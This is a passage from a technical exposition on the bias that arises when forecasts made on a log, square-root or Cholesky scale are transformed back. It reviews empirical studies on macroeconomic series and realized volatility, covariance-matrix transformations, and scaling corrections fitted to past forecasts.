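Removing the bias can only reduce the mean squared error by a limited amount. Take a log model with normal errors and known parameters, and write c = exp(v/2) for the correct factor. The naive forecast has a squared bias of f²(c − 1)², and the outcome has a variance of f²c²(c² − 1) that no forecast can remove. The squared bias therefore raises the mean squared error by a fraction

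(c − 1)/(c²(c + 1))

If log errors are normal with variance v, the naive forecast's mean squared error exceeds the corrected forecast's by 4.9 percent at v = 0.25 and by at most 9.0 percent, when v is about 0.96. At that v, the naive forecast is 38 percent too low, which is a serious problem for anyone adding up forecasts, even though correcting it barely changes the squared error. For one-quarter forecasts of US investment, where v = 0.0026, the difference in squared error is only 0.06 percent.

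At a horizon of one period, noise in the estimated variance rarely cancels the gain from the correction. With n independent normal residuals and small v, the noise in the correction factor is about √(2/n) times the bias. For 200 residuals, that is 10 percent of the bias, which adds about 1 percent of the squared bias to the mean squared error. Fat tails increase the noise, but if the corrected forecast is less accurate than the naive one, the correction usually has some other problem as well.

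One such problem is error in the estimated coefficients. Because the exponential function is convex, noise in the log forecast itself pushes the average exponentiated forecast up, while ignoring future shocks pushes it down. van Garderen (2005), in *Forecasting Growth and Levels in Loglinear Unit Root Models*, worked out the balance for random walks in logs. For growth over h periods, with a drift estimated from T observed changes and shocks of variance σ², the approximately unbiased factor is

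exp(½σ²(h − h²/T))

The usual correction omits h²/T. With T = 100 and h = 16, its exponent is 19 percent too large.

Forecasts of the level are further complicated because a series that happens to end high also produces a high estimate of the drift, so the forecaster multiplies a high starting level by an exaggerated growth rate. In the simplest case, van Garderen's formula implies that the factor that removes the bias on average over all possible histories is about exp(−½σ²(h + h²/T)). This is below one, so the usual upward correction moves the forecast in the wrong direction. But van Garderen also proves that when the model includes a linear trend, no forecast is unbiased given the last observation. A Bayesian forecaster with a flat prior, who holds the data fixed and averages over plausible drifts, would adjust upward for the same uncertainty.

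Some recent models correct downward for estimation error. *A Matrix-Variate Log-Normal Model for Covariance Matrices* (2026) treats its exponentiated estimates of log variances as biased upward and uses a second-order expansion to compute a separate adjustment for each period. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Snow-Fed Basins through Agentic Discovery* (2026) subtracts a variance term from its forecasts of log quantiles because the estimates contain noise; exact quantiles would need no correction. The subtraction reduced the average quantile loss by 2.0 percent for single-month forecasts and 3.1 percent for April–July totals, and cut the median volume bias by 63.8 percent.

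Long horizons create another problem, because the forecaster has to extrapolate the error variance from estimated coefficients. Suppose log sales follow a random walk with a shock variance of 0.05. Sixteen periods ahead, the correct factor is exp(0.4) = 1.49. A forecaster who estimates the coefficient on last period's value as 0.95 instead of 1 gets a factor of 1.23, while an estimate of 1.05 gives 2.51. Overestimating the coefficient therefore distorts the correction much more than underestimating it by the same amount, and the occasional very high forecast can dominate the mean squared error.

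Corrections fitted to past forecasts also reduce bias but add estimation error. Brini found that for forecasts 22 days ahead, the estimation error in an affine correction outweighed the bias it removed.

### The evidence on US investment and GNP

Ariño and Franses fitted a vector autoregression to the logs of US real GNP and investment through 1980 and forecast the next 29 quarters. The variance-based correction lowered the root mean squared error from 110.7 to 109.0 for GNP and from 66.9 to 66.3 for investment, in billions of 1982 dollars. The corrected forecast was closer to the outcome in 18 of 29 quarters for GNP and 20 of 29 for investment. They concluded that the correction was especially valuable at long horizons.

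Haywood showed that these gains depended on the choice of starting date. The model did not predict the recession of 1981–82, so its GNP forecasts were too high for 11 consecutive quarters and then too low for the last 17. The correction always raises a forecast, so it was certain to make the forecasts worse in the first period and, unless it was far too large, to improve them in the second. The 18 quarters in which the correction improved the GNP forecast are the 18 in which the naive forecast was too low. All 29 forecasts start from the same date, so they are far from 29 independent tests. When Haywood started the same model's forecasts in the third quarter of 1978, all 39 naive GNP forecasts were too high, so any upward correction would have made every one worse.

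Even in the original period, the correction did not improve every measure. The naive GNP forecasts were already too high by 9.7 billion dollars on average, and the correction increased this to 15.2 billion. Haywood also found mistakes in the separate results for the last 20 quarters. The reported mean error for GNP was larger than the mean absolute error, which is impossible. The mean squared error of the naive forecast was 6,468, not the reported 2,511.

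The choice of model mattered more than the correction. Haywood compared the vector autoregression to a random walk with drift, fitted separately to each logged series.

| Root mean squared error, 29 quarters | GNP, naive | GNP, corrected | Investment, naive | Investment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 110.7 | 109.0 | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| Random walk with drift | 95.0 | 95.1 | 63.1 | 58.5 |

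The random walk was more accurate for both series, with or without the correction. Correcting it helped for investment and made almost no difference for GNP.

### Bårdsen and Lütkepohl's simulations

Bårdsen and Lütkepohl tested the correction on artificial data from a known model. The model had three logged variables: a random walk, a stationary variable, and one that tended to return slowly to a long-run relationship with the other two. They gave the shocks a variance of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, generated 10,000 samples of 100 observations for each setting, and forecast up to 16 periods ahead. In each sample, they chose the number of lags, tested for long-run relationships and estimated the coefficients, as a forecaster with real data would.

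The correction did not improve forecasts of the stationary variable at any horizon, which is unsurprising because the correct factor never exceeds about 1.03, even with the largest shocks. For the random walk, the correction helped slightly at short horizons. At longer horizons, the naive forecast was generally more accurate for both trending variables, and its advantage grew with the horizon and the shock variance.

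The naive forecast also did clearly better for the ratio of the two trending variables. The true ratio is stationary, so its error variance is bounded. But with 100 observations, the tests often lack the power to detect the long-run relationship, and a model that omits this relationship can imply an error variance that keeps growing.

Bårdsen and Lütkepohl then returned to the US data, estimating the model on the first 100 quarters and re-estimating it each quarter. They evaluated forecasts over the remaining 65 quarters, separately for each horizon. The corrected and naive forecasts had very similar errors at short horizons, and the naive forecast was generally better at longer ones. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl attributed the gains Ariño and Franses had found to averaging errors across horizons from a single starting date, and recommended the naive forecast for applied work.

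That recommendation is convincing for squared error on macroeconomic series, where there is little bias to remove at short horizons and the variance is hard to extrapolate to long ones. It is less convincing for other data, such as daily variances. The largest shock variance in the simulations is 19 times that of US investment, and it belongs to a system with a random walk. Daily variances have even larger log errors but, unlike that system, tend to return to their usual level, and forecasters often have thousands of observations. Naive forecasts can also have a lower squared error without adding up to the right total.

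### Which correction works best for logs

In *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts*, Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova (2020) compared several corrections in simulations and on realized volatilities, and found none that was best everywhere. They recommend either always applying the variance-based correction or first testing whether the log series is highly persistent, meaning that shocks fade very slowly. With the test, the forecaster applies the correction only if persistence is low and otherwise uses the naive forecast.

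Titova's thesis contains an earlier version of the study with detailed results. Besides the naive, variance-based and smearing forecasts, it includes a method that estimates the log model by minimizing the Linex loss, exp(u) − u − 1, where u is the log outcome minus the log forecast. Since exp(u) is the outcome divided by the forecast, this loss is the same as QLIKE. The exponentiated forecast therefore targets the conditional mean directly and needs no correction.

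The simulations used log series with an error variance of 0.25, estimation samples of 200 to 1,000 observations and 10,000 repetitions. Each value in a series depended on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5, the variance-based correction was generally best or close to it, even when the errors were not normal, and smearing was almost as good. The Linex method did better when the errors were strongly skewed to the left.

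The variance-based correction's success under skewed errors is weak evidence that it would work in cases like the wholesaler's. Skewness in these simulations ranged from about −0.85 to 0.67, compared with 2.7 in the wholesaler's residuals. With the simulations' skewness and an error variance of 0.25, the variance-based factor is within 2 percent of the correct one, so smearing could barely improve on it.

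The evidence on persistence is also limited, because Titova's finer comparison used errors from a t-distribution, whose tails are so fat that the exponentiated variable has no finite mean. With 200 observations, the naive forecast roughly matched the variance-based correction at a coefficient of 0.9 and was much better at 0.95 and 0.98. But there was no conditional mean to forecast, and a few extreme draws can determine such a ranking. Titova attributes the result to the difficulty of estimating the variance when a series is close to a random walk. The variance of one-period residuals is not especially hard to estimate in such a series, however, so errors in the coefficients may matter more.

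Titova's test on real data used 3,255 daily realized variances from the end of 2001 to the end of 2014 for the S&P 500 index and three stocks. Titova forecast one day ahead with a Log-HAR model that included an added quarterly average, re-estimating it on moving windows of 200 to 1,000 days. The table converts the reported log ratios into percentage differences in mean squared error from the variance-based forecast. Negative numbers mean the alternative was more accurate.

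| Asset | Naive, 200 days | Naive, 1,000 days | Smearing, 200 days | Smearing, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −2.5% | +2.5% | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| American Express | −3.3% | +1.1% | +0.2% | +0.3% |
| Exxon Mobil | −3.7% | +3.8% | +0.4% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.5% | +4.8% | +0.9% | +0.1% |

With 200 days of data, the naive forecast was more accurate than the variance-corrected forecast for all four assets. With 500 days or more, the corrected forecast was always more accurate, though for American Express the margin was only 0.1 percent until the window reached 1,000 days. The gains at 1,000 days are plausible, since an error variance of 0.3 allows a gain of at most 5.5 percent under normality. Smearing gave almost the same results as the variance-based correction because the residuals were only mildly skewed (skewness between 0.13 and 0.24). A HAR model fitted directly to the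 variances, which needs no correction, had a mean squared error 3 to 82 percent higher than that of the corrected log model.

These results suggest that persistence alone may not be a reliable basis for deciding whether to correct. Persistence was high for all four assets, with coefficients on past log variances summing to between 0.96 and 0.98, yet the correction still helped once the estimation window was long enough.

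## Why the formulas are hard to apply to covariance matrices

A forecaster needs the error variance of only one series to correct the forecast of a single variance. Forecasters usually transform the many entries of a covariance matrix together so that the rebuilt matrix is valid. The correction for one entry then depends on the errors in several others.

### Positive definiteness

Suppose three assets, A, B and C, each have a variance of 1. A forecaster predicts a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. Each number is a possible correlation, but the three cannot hold together. Take a portfolio with one unit each of B and C and a short position of 1.8 units in A, which gains when A falls. According to the forecast, its variance is

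1.8² + 1 + 1 + 2(0.5) − 2(1.8)(0.9) − 2(1.8)(0.9) = −0.24

A variance cannot be negative, and a program that searches for the least risky portfolio would pick this kind of position. If the other two correlations are 0.9, the correlation between B and C must be above 0.62.

Applying Fisher z to each pair keeps every correlation between −1 and 1, but it does not generally make the matrix positive definite (Chen, Fei and Yu, 2025, *Multivariate stochastic volatility models based on generalized Fisher transformation*). Forecasters therefore split the matrix into pieces that can take any value, forecast the pieces, and recombine them so that the resulting matrix is always valid.

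| Transformation | Pieces to forecast | How the forecaster rebuilds the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesky factor | entries of a triangular matrix C | multiply C′ by C |
| Partial correlation vine | log variances, and Fisher z of ordinary and partial correlations | combine the correlations step by step, then multiply by the volatilities |
| Matrix logarithm | entries of the logarithm of the whole matrix | take the matrix exponential |
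| Generalized Fisher transformation | log variances, and off-diagonal entries of the logarithm of the correlation matrix | solve for the correlation matrix numerically, then multiply by the volatilities |

All four need d(d + 1)/2 pieces for d assets, or 21 for six stocks and 465 for 30. Log variances remain a common choice. Quiroz, Tafakori and Manner (2024), in *Forecasting realized covariances using HAR-type models*, compared methods on 30 stocks and strongly preferred modelling the logs of the individual volatilities to modelling the volatilities directly.

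### The bias of Cholesky forecasts

Chiriac and Voev (2010), in *Modelling and Forecasting Multivariate Realized Volatility*, forecast the entries of the Cholesky factor. For two assets, C has a and b in its top row and 0 and c in its bottom row. Multiplying C′ by C gives

variance of asset 1 = a²

covariance = ab

variance of asset 2 = b² + c²

So a is the volatility of asset 1, b is the correlation times the volatility of asset 2, and c² is the part of asset 2's variance that has no linear relation to asset 1. Any forecasts of a, b and c give a positive definite matrix as long as a and c are not zero, even if the forecast of a is negative.

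For any number of assets, let Ĉ be the conditional mean of C and U = C − Ĉ the forecast error. Then

C′C = Ĉ′Ĉ + Ĉ′U + U′Ĉ + U′U

The forecaster knows Ĉ, and U averages zero, so the two middle terms drop out of the expectation:

E[C′C] = Ĉ′Ĉ + E[U′U]

The naive forecast is Ĉ′Ĉ, and the correction is E[U′U]. The correction's entry for assets i and j is the sum of Cov(u_ki, u_kj) over the rows k of C, where u_ki is the error in row k and column i. The result extends the rule for square roots, E[Z²] = m² + v, and neither requires normal errors.

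Suppose the forecasts are a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2, with error variances of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15.

| Entry | Naive forecast | Correction | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of asset 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| Variance of asset 2 | 5 | 0.10 + 0.15 | 5.25 |
| Covariance, if the errors in a and b have covariance 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Covariance, if the errors in a and b have covariance −0.05 | 2 | −0.05 | 1.95 |

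Both naive variance forecasts are 4.8 percent too low. This method's naive variance forecasts are always too low when there is any uncertainty, because the correction is a sum of error variances. The naive covariance forecast can be too low or too high. If market turmoil raises both volatilities and the correlation stays at the same positive value, a and b rise together and the naive covariance is too low. News about the first company alone can raise a but leave the covariance ab unchanged. Then b must fall, so the errors in a and b have opposite signs and the naive covariance is too high.

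The pieces also depend on the order of the assets. Correcting the variance of the first asset requires one error variance, while correcting that of the sixth requires six. In practice the order may not matter much. When Chiriac and Voev reversed the order of their six stocks, the root mean squared error of the one-day forecasts rose only from 3.897 to 3.898.

### Estimating the error covariances

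With six stocks, the errors in the 21 pieces have 231 distinct variances and covariances. The correction uses only 56 of them, because only errors in the same row of C multiply each other. Of these, 21 are error variances, which correct the stocks' variances, and 35 are error covariances, which correct the covariances between stocks.

A forecaster who fits a separate model to each piece estimates the 21 error variances but none of the 35 covariances, because a model of one series has no parameter linking its errors to those of another. In *A Multivariate Volatility Vine Copula Model*, Brechmann, Heiden and Okhrin (2015) modelled each Cholesky entry separately and then joined the errors with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together whatever their individual distributions. Barthel and colleagues argue that because the separate models are estimated independently, there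 is no feasible way to estimate the error covariance matrix consistently, meaning that the estimate approaches the true matrix as data accumulate.

Separate fitting can also violate the derivation's assumption that Ĉ is the mean of C given everything the forecaster knows. A model of b alone ignores the history of a. If high values of a tend to precede higher values of b than that model predicts, the error in b is correlated with the forecast of a, and the terms Ĉ′U and U′Ĉ no longer average zero.

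Still, the claim that no consistent estimate is feasible seems too strong. The forecaster can line up the residuals of the 21 models by date and average their products. If the models are right and the relationship between the errors is stable, these averages converge to the true covariances. If the error variances change from day to day, the forecaster can divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation before averaging the products, then multiply the resulting correlations by the standard deviations predicted for tomorrow. The copula is already an estimate of how the standardized errors move together.

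The alternative is to estimate the error covariances jointly with the forecasting model, but the number of parameters grows quickly as assets are added. In *Forecasting Multivariate Volatility using the VARFIMA Model on Realized Covariance Cholesky Factors*, Halbleib and Voev did this for only two stocks, letting the error covariance matrix change daily. Their specification uses 12 parameters for the error covariances and would need 273 for six stocks.

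### Attempts to apply the Cholesky correction

In a working paper with the same title as their 2010 article, Chiriac and Voev (2008) approximated the error covariance matrix from three estimated parameters and the sample covariances of the Cholesky entries. Across 200 one-day forecasts for six stocks, they found no significant difference between corrected and uncorrected forecasts, and dropped the correction to save computation.

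Halbleib and Voev tested the correction on 200 one-day forecasts for Hewlett-Packard and JPMorgan. In four versions of the model, the root mean squared error was between 3.40 and 3.41 with the correction and about 3.28 without it. They concluded that the uncorrected forecasts were better.

Halbleib and Voev's other results suggest that they applied the correction with the wrong sign. They regressed realized variances on the forecasts, and a least-squares line passes through the averages of both variables, so one can tell from the coefficients which set of forecasts was lower on average. In all four versions, the corrected variance forecasts were lower than the uncorrected ones, although the formula can only raise a variance forecast. The regressions also imply that the uncorrected variance forecasts were already too low on average, as expected from the algebra. They also warn that the correction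 could in theory produce a matrix that is not positive definite. Subtracting E[U′U] can cause this, but adding it cannot, because E[U′U] is positive semidefinite.

The same sign problem appears in the 2010 article. Chiriac and Voev define the error as forecast minus outcome, so its mean should be minus the sum of the error covariances, but they give it as plus the sum. They also found that observed volatilities were slightly below forecast volatilities on average, and wrote that the theory suggests this upward bias. Back-transformation cannot produce an upward bias, because it adds no bias to the naive forecast of the first stock's volatility, which is simply a, and it makes the naive volatility forecasts for the other stocks too low. Something else, such as an error in the model, must have raised the forecasts.

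So Halbleib and Voev's comparison is poor evidence against the correct formula. Another reason the 2008 result is hard to interpret is that removing a bias of a few percent changes the squared error very little, and 200 forecasts may be too few to detect that change.

### Partial correlation vines

Barthel and colleagues model variances and correlations instead of Cholesky entries. To keep the matrix positive definite, they replace some correlations with partial correlations, which hold other assets fixed. A vine specifies which ordinary and partial correlations to use.

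With three assets, the forecaster chooses one to be in the middle. Take American Express (1), Citigroup (2) and JPMorgan (3), with Citigroup in the middle. The forecaster models the ordinary correlations r₁₂ and r₂₃, and replaces r₁₃ with the partial correlation

r₁₃;₂ = (r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃)/√((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

On average, r₁₂ was 0.456, r₂₃ was 0.547 and r₁₃ was 0.433, which gives a partial correlation of 0.247. Much of the correlation between American Express and JPMorgan therefore comes from each one's correlation with Citigroup.

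The forecaster predicts the three log variances and the Fisher z values of r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃;₂. After back-transformation, the last correlation follows from

r₁₃ = r₁₂r₂₃ + r₁₃;₂√((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Any values of r₁₂, r₂₃ and the partial correlation r₁₃;₂ between −1 and 1 give a valid correlation matrix, because its determinant is (1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)(1 − r₁₃;₂²), which is always positive. The impossible forecast at the start of this section cannot arise, because with A in the middle it would require a partial correlation of (0.5 − 0.81)/0.19 = −1.63.

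The price of this guarantee is that the forecast for one pair inherits errors from the others. The mean of r₁₂r₂₃ is the product of the two means plus their covariance, and the square root bends as well. Written in terms of the three Fisher z values, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃;₂, the last correlation is

r₁₃ = tanh(z₁)tanh(z₂) + tanh(z₃)/(cosh(z₁)cosh(z₂))

The second-order approximation for a single variable extends to this case. The conditional mean is approximately the naive forecast plus

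½ΣᵢΣⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of r₁₃ with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ. The correction thus needs all three error variances and all three error covariances.

The table applies this to the average correlations above, assuming an error variance of 0.025 for each z, which is close to the squared errors of the basic HAR model for the two Citigroup correlations.

| How the forecaster obtains the American Express–JPMorgan correlation | Naive forecast too high by |
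|---|---|
| Through Citigroup, with unrelated errors | 0.016 |
| Through Citigroup, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in z₁ and z₂ | 0.008 |
| Directly from its own Fisher z | 0.009 |

The bias for this pair therefore depends on how the forecast errors for two other pairs move together. It also depends on the choice of vine, since putting American Express or JPMorgan in the middle would let the forecaster model the pair directly.

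A covariance is the correlation times both volatilities, so errors in all three affect its forecast. Suppose the errors in the two log variances are normal, with variances of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.1. The mean of the product of the volatilities is then exp(0.6/8), or 1.078, times its naive forecast. If the correlation errors are unrelated to the volatility errors, the first row of the table implies that the naive covariance forecast is about 4 percent too low, because the naive forecast of the volatility product is too low by more than the naive correlation is too high. If correlations tend to rise unexpectedly when volatilities do, the shortfall is larger.

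Six stocks can be arranged in 23,040 vines. Barthel and colleagues choose one by taking the strongest average correlations first, and choose again for each of 75 monthly test periods. In the vine they report for the full sample, the forecaster recovers the correlation between Home Depot and JPMorgan last, using that pair's partial correlation and the correlations of all 14 other pairs. Barthel and colleagues call a theoretical correction "practically infeasible" and instead scale the volatility forecasts to match past levels, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

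### Logarithms of whole matrices

Bauer and Vorkink (2007), in *Multivariate Realized Stock Market Volatility*, take the logarithm of the entire covariance matrix. This replaces each eigenvalue (the variance along one of the matrix's principal directions) with its log and leaves the directions unchanged. The matrix exponential reverses this and turns any real symmetric matrix into a positive definite one.

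The entries of the log matrix do not correspond one-to-one to variances and covariances. In Bauer and Vorkink's two-asset example, both variances are 1 and the correlation is r. The off-diagonal entry of the log matrix is the Fisher z of r, and both diagonal entries are ½log(1 − r²), so they change with the correlation even though the variances stay at 1.

Uncertainty about a correlation can bias the variance forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's correlation will be 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, and both variances are certain to be 1. The diagonal entries of the log matrix average −0.255 and the off-diagonal entry averages 0.549. Converting these averages back gives variances of 0.894 and a covariance of 0.447, while the true means are 1 and 0.4. The naive variance forecasts are almost 11 percent too low, even though both variances were certain. In general, the naive forecast of the sum of the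 variances is never too high, though the forecast of a single variance can be.

Bauer and Vorkink derived a correction, but according to Chiriac and Voev it holds only under restrictive assumptions, so in practice Bauer and Vorkink recommend scaling the forecasts to the level of the data.

The generalized Fisher transformation, which Chen and colleagues credit to Archakov and Hansen, avoids mixing variances with correlations by taking the logarithm of the correlation matrix alone. It keeps only the off-diagonal entries of the result. Any values for these entries correspond to exactly one valid correlation matrix, and the order of the assets does not matter. With two assets, the transformation is the ordinary Fisher z. In the example above, it would give a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.4 but leave the variances at 1.

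With more than two assets, the inverse has no closed form, so the forecaster has to compute the correlation matrix iteratively. A simple formula for the bias is therefore unlikely, but the forecaster can still convert as many simulated values as needed.

### Computing the mean without a formula

Barthel and colleagues already average simulated matrices, drawing the shocks for all 21 pieces jointly from a copula. If the simulated joint distribution is right and the mean is finite, this average approaches the conditional mean, whichever vine copula they use.

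Their statement that the nonlinear back-transformation causes bias is therefore true of a naive forecast but not of the average they compute. The same applies to the Cholesky model with a copula, because averaging simulated values of C′C gives Ĉ′Ĉ plus the error covariances implied by the simulation, which are what the theoretical correction would add. Brechmann and colleagues observe that the copula directly affects their point forecasts. It would not affect a naive forecast, because it changes how the errors move together but not the forecasts of the individual pieces.

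Deriving a formula by hand for every vine may fairly be called "infeasible", but a forecaster can still compute the mean. Even the second-order approximation is feasible, since a computer can evaluate the second derivatives numerically. Describing the joint errors well is harder, and both simulation and a formula depend on it. A forecaster who trusts the copula enough to simulate from it can also calculate the error covariances from the simulated shocks. Weigand (2014), in *Matrix Box-Cox Models for Multivariate Realized Volatility*, uses simulation to correct the bias of point forecasts in models that apply Box-Cox transformations to covariance matrices.

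For one-day forecasts, the forecaster can avoid choosing a copula by applying smearing with each day's 21 residuals kept together, which preserves any dependence among the errors. If the error variances change over time, the forecaster needs to rescale the residuals first.

Several errors can survive the averaging:

- **The error variances may be wrong.** If the simulation uses a variance of 0.2 for normal log errors and the true figure is 0.3, the variance forecast is 4.9 percent too low. This could easily happen early in a crisis.
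- **The dependence may be wrong.** In the two-asset Cholesky example, a simulation that treats the errors in a and b as unrelated gives a covariance of 2.00 when the true mean is 2.05 or 1.95.
- **The forecasts of the pieces may be off.** Separate models can miss spillovers between assets, and any model can miss a lasting change in the level of volatility.

If the simulation is otherwise sound, scaling the averaged forecasts to match past levels corrects mainly for these modelling errors rather than for a missing retransformation formula.

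The mean is impossible to compute only when it is infinite. Barthel and colleagues allow the errors of the log variances to follow a skewed generalized error distribution, whose shape parameter controls the thickness of the tails. If that parameter is below 1, the exponentiated variable has no finite mean, as with the t-distributed errors in Titova's simulations. The average of any finite number of draws would still look ordinary, but it would not converge as the forecaster added more. Cholesky forecasts are safer because they are squared rather than exponentiated, so the mean is finite as long as the errors have a finite variance.

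## Scaling forecasts to match observed levels

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can correct the level of new ones by level matching, which requires no formula or simulation. If observed volatility has averaged 5 percent more than forecast volatility, the forecaster multiplies the next forecast by 1.05. The multiplier is called the scaling factor, and the past forecasts used to estimate it make up the correction window.

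### The rule for volatilities

Barthel and colleagues use a version of level matching that they credit to Chiriac and Voev. For stock j, let y_j(t) be the realized variance on day t and f_j(t) the variance forecast for that day. If the correction window runs from day s to the latest observed day T, the scaling factor is

k_j = average of √y_j(t)/√f_j(t) over t = s, …, T

The forecaster multiplies tomorrow's volatility forecast, √f_j(T + 1), by k_j. Suppose a stock's volatility forecasts for the last three days were 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, and the observed volatilities were 1.3, 0.9 and 1.1. The ratios of observed to forecast volatility are 1.083, 0.9 and 1.1, and k_j is their average, 1.028. A forecast of 1.50 for tomorrow becomes 1.54. Each stock has its own factor, and the scaling doesn't change the forecast correlations.

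The rule avoids estimating the error covariances. Chiriac and Voev did not include it in their 2008 working paper, but in their 2010 article they suggested using past data to correct the bias, as Bauer and Vorkink had already recommended for matrix logarithms. Halbleib and Voev report that this correction did not help in Chiriac and Voev's example, but they warn against generalizing from one case.

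Volatility researchers also use such factors to prepare their data. Realized variance from trading hours misses overnight price changes. Yamauchi and Omori (2020), in *Dynamic factor, leverage and realized covariances in multivariate stochastic volatility*, adjust for this with a 2005 method by Hansen and Lunde. They multiply each stock's realized variances by a constant, the sample variance of its daily returns divided by its average realized variance. For ten US stocks, most of these constants were above one. The constants correct the measurements, so a forecaster who uses them should apply them before comparing forecasts with outcomes.

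### Effect on a covariance matrix

Take two assets with forecast volatilities of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5. Their scaling factors are 1.05 and 1.10.

| Entry | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of asset 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Volatility of asset 2 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Variance of asset 1 | 1.00 | 1.1025 |
| Variance of asset 2 | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| Covariance | 1.00 | 1.155 |
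| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The covariance is the correlation times both volatilities, so it rises by a factor of 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155. The correlation does not change, because the covariance and the product of the volatilities rise by the same factor.

The scaled matrix also stays positive definite, for any number of assets. Under the scaled matrix, a portfolio with holdings w₁ and w₂ has the same variance as a portfolio with holdings 1.05w₁ and 1.10w₂ under the original matrix. The original matrix gives every portfolio a positive variance, so the scaled one does too. Scaling each entry by its own past ratio does not guarantee a positive definite matrix. If two assets have a correlation of 0.95 and the forecaster raises their covariance by 6 percent without changing the variances, the implied correlation is 1.007.

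Leaving the correlations unchanged also leaves in place any bias from the Fisher z transformation. With an error variance of 0.025 in z, a naive correlation of 0.5 is about 0.009 too high. Correcting this bias would lower the scaled covariance from 1.155 to about 1.133.

Correlations can also be matched to an observed level, but this takes more work. Yamauchi and Omori do this for realized correlations, which tend to be too low when the intraday intervals are very short. They take the logarithm of each day's correlation matrix and add a constant matrix, chosen so that the average equals the logarithm of the correlation matrix of daily returns. An iterative procedure then turns each day's result back into a valid correlation matrix. The match holds only on the log scale. With two assets, the method adds a constant to every Fisher z, so if the correlations are positive, their average is slightly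 below the target once they are transformed back.

### Mean of ratios, ratio of means and other variants

There are several ways to turn a record of forecasts f and outcomes y into a correction. The table applies five of them to forecasts of 1 and 4 with outcomes of 2 and 4.

| Method | Formula | Estimate | Corrected forecasts | Total (observed: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | average of y/f | 1.50 | 1.50 and 6.00 | 7.5 |
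| Median ratio | median of y/f | 1.50 | 1.50 and 6.00 | 7.5 |
| Ratio of means | Σy/Σf | 1.20 | 1.20 and 4.80 | 6.0 |
| Regression through the origin | Σfy/Σf² | 1.06 | 1.06 and 4.24 | 5.3 |
| Affine correction | a + b·f | a = 1.33, b = 0.67 | 2.00 and 4.00 | 6.0 |

Of the four scaling factors, only the ratio of means matches the observed total. An affine correction replaces f with a + b·f, where a and b come from a least-squares regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. It also matches the total, because the regression includes an intercept. It fits both outcomes perfectly, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because a line can pass through any two points.

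The mean of ratios, the ratio of means and the regression through the origin are all weighted averages of the same daily ratios. The first weights every day equally, the second weights each day by its forecast, and the third weights each day by its squared forecast. Suppose the window has 95 calm days with a variance forecast of 1 and five crisis days with a forecast of 10. The crisis days have 5 percent of the weight in the mean of ratios, 34 percent in the ratio of means and 84 percent in the regression.

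Forecasts that are far too low distort the mean of ratios more. A forecast of 0.1 for an outcome of 1 gives a ratio of 10, and if the other 99 ratios average 1, this one raises the mean to 1.09. Brini limits each volatility forecast to the range observed over the previous 1,000 days, because QLIKE grows without bound as the forecast approaches zero. The same limits would also reduce the effect of very low forecasts on a mean of ratios.

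The best choice depends partly on the loss. Regression through the origin gives the lowest squared error over the window of any scaling factor. For QLIKE, write A for the mean of y/f on the variance scale. If the forecaster multiplies every variance forecast by c, the average QLIKE over the window is

A/c + log c + terms that do not depend on c

The derivative of the average QLIKE loss with respect to the scaling factor c is (c − A)/c², where A is the mean of the variance ratios. It is zero at c = A, so A is the best scaling factor for QLIKE, at least on past data. The ratio of means is the natural choice for budgets and other totals.

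If the conditional mean is always the same multiple of the forecast, all three factors estimate that multiple, so they differ less in large samples. A naive forecast from a log model has this property when the log errors always have the same distribution. Each ratio y/f is exp(e), where e is the log forecast error, so the mean of ratios is a smearing factor computed from forecast errors instead of regression residuals. It therefore also reflects any drift in the model.

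Scaling by the median ratio does not correct retransformation bias. When the log errors are symmetric around zero, half the outcomes lie above the naive forecast, so the median ratio is 1 and scaling by it does not change the forecast. With normal errors and a variance of 0.22, the mean ratio would be 1.12. The median ratio can correct a shift in the model, and a few extreme days hardly affect it.

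### When an affine correction fits better

When the error variance is constant, retransformation bias is a fixed percentage for logs and a fixed amount for square roots, so scaling suits logs but not square roots. In the earlier square-root example, naive forecasts of 4 and 100 should be 5 and 101. Scaling by the ratio of means, 106/104 or 1.019, gives 4.08 and 101.9, so the low forecast is still too low and the high one is now too high. The mean of ratios is 1.13, which raises the forecast of 100 to 113. An affine correction with a = 1 and b = 1 adds 1 to each forecast, which gives the correct values.

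An affine correction can also fix forecasts that move too much. In the table's example, the low forecast was too low and the high one was right. The fitted line leaves the high forecast of 4 unchanged and lowers a forecast of 10 to 8, while the ratio of means would raise it to 12. Halbleib and Voev run this regression as a test, as does Brini. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that the forecasts need no affine correction.

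The second parameter adds estimation error, which can outweigh the benefit, as Brini found at the 22-day horizon. A negative intercept can also push a low forecast below zero. For a covariance matrix, the forecaster can apply a separate affine correction to each volatility and keep the forecast correlations. The matrix remains positive definite if every corrected volatility is positive.

### Scaling volatility corrects only half of the variance bias

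Barthel and colleagues' rule matches average volatility, but portfolio calculations need the mean of the variance. Suppose a model forecasts log variance as m, with a normal error e of variance v. The naive variance forecast is exp(m), the naive volatility forecast is exp(m/2), and the observed volatility is exp(m/2 + e/2). The ratio of observed to forecast volatility is therefore exp(e/2).

Since e/2 has variance v/4, the average ratio over a long window approaches

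E[exp(e/2)] = exp(v/8)

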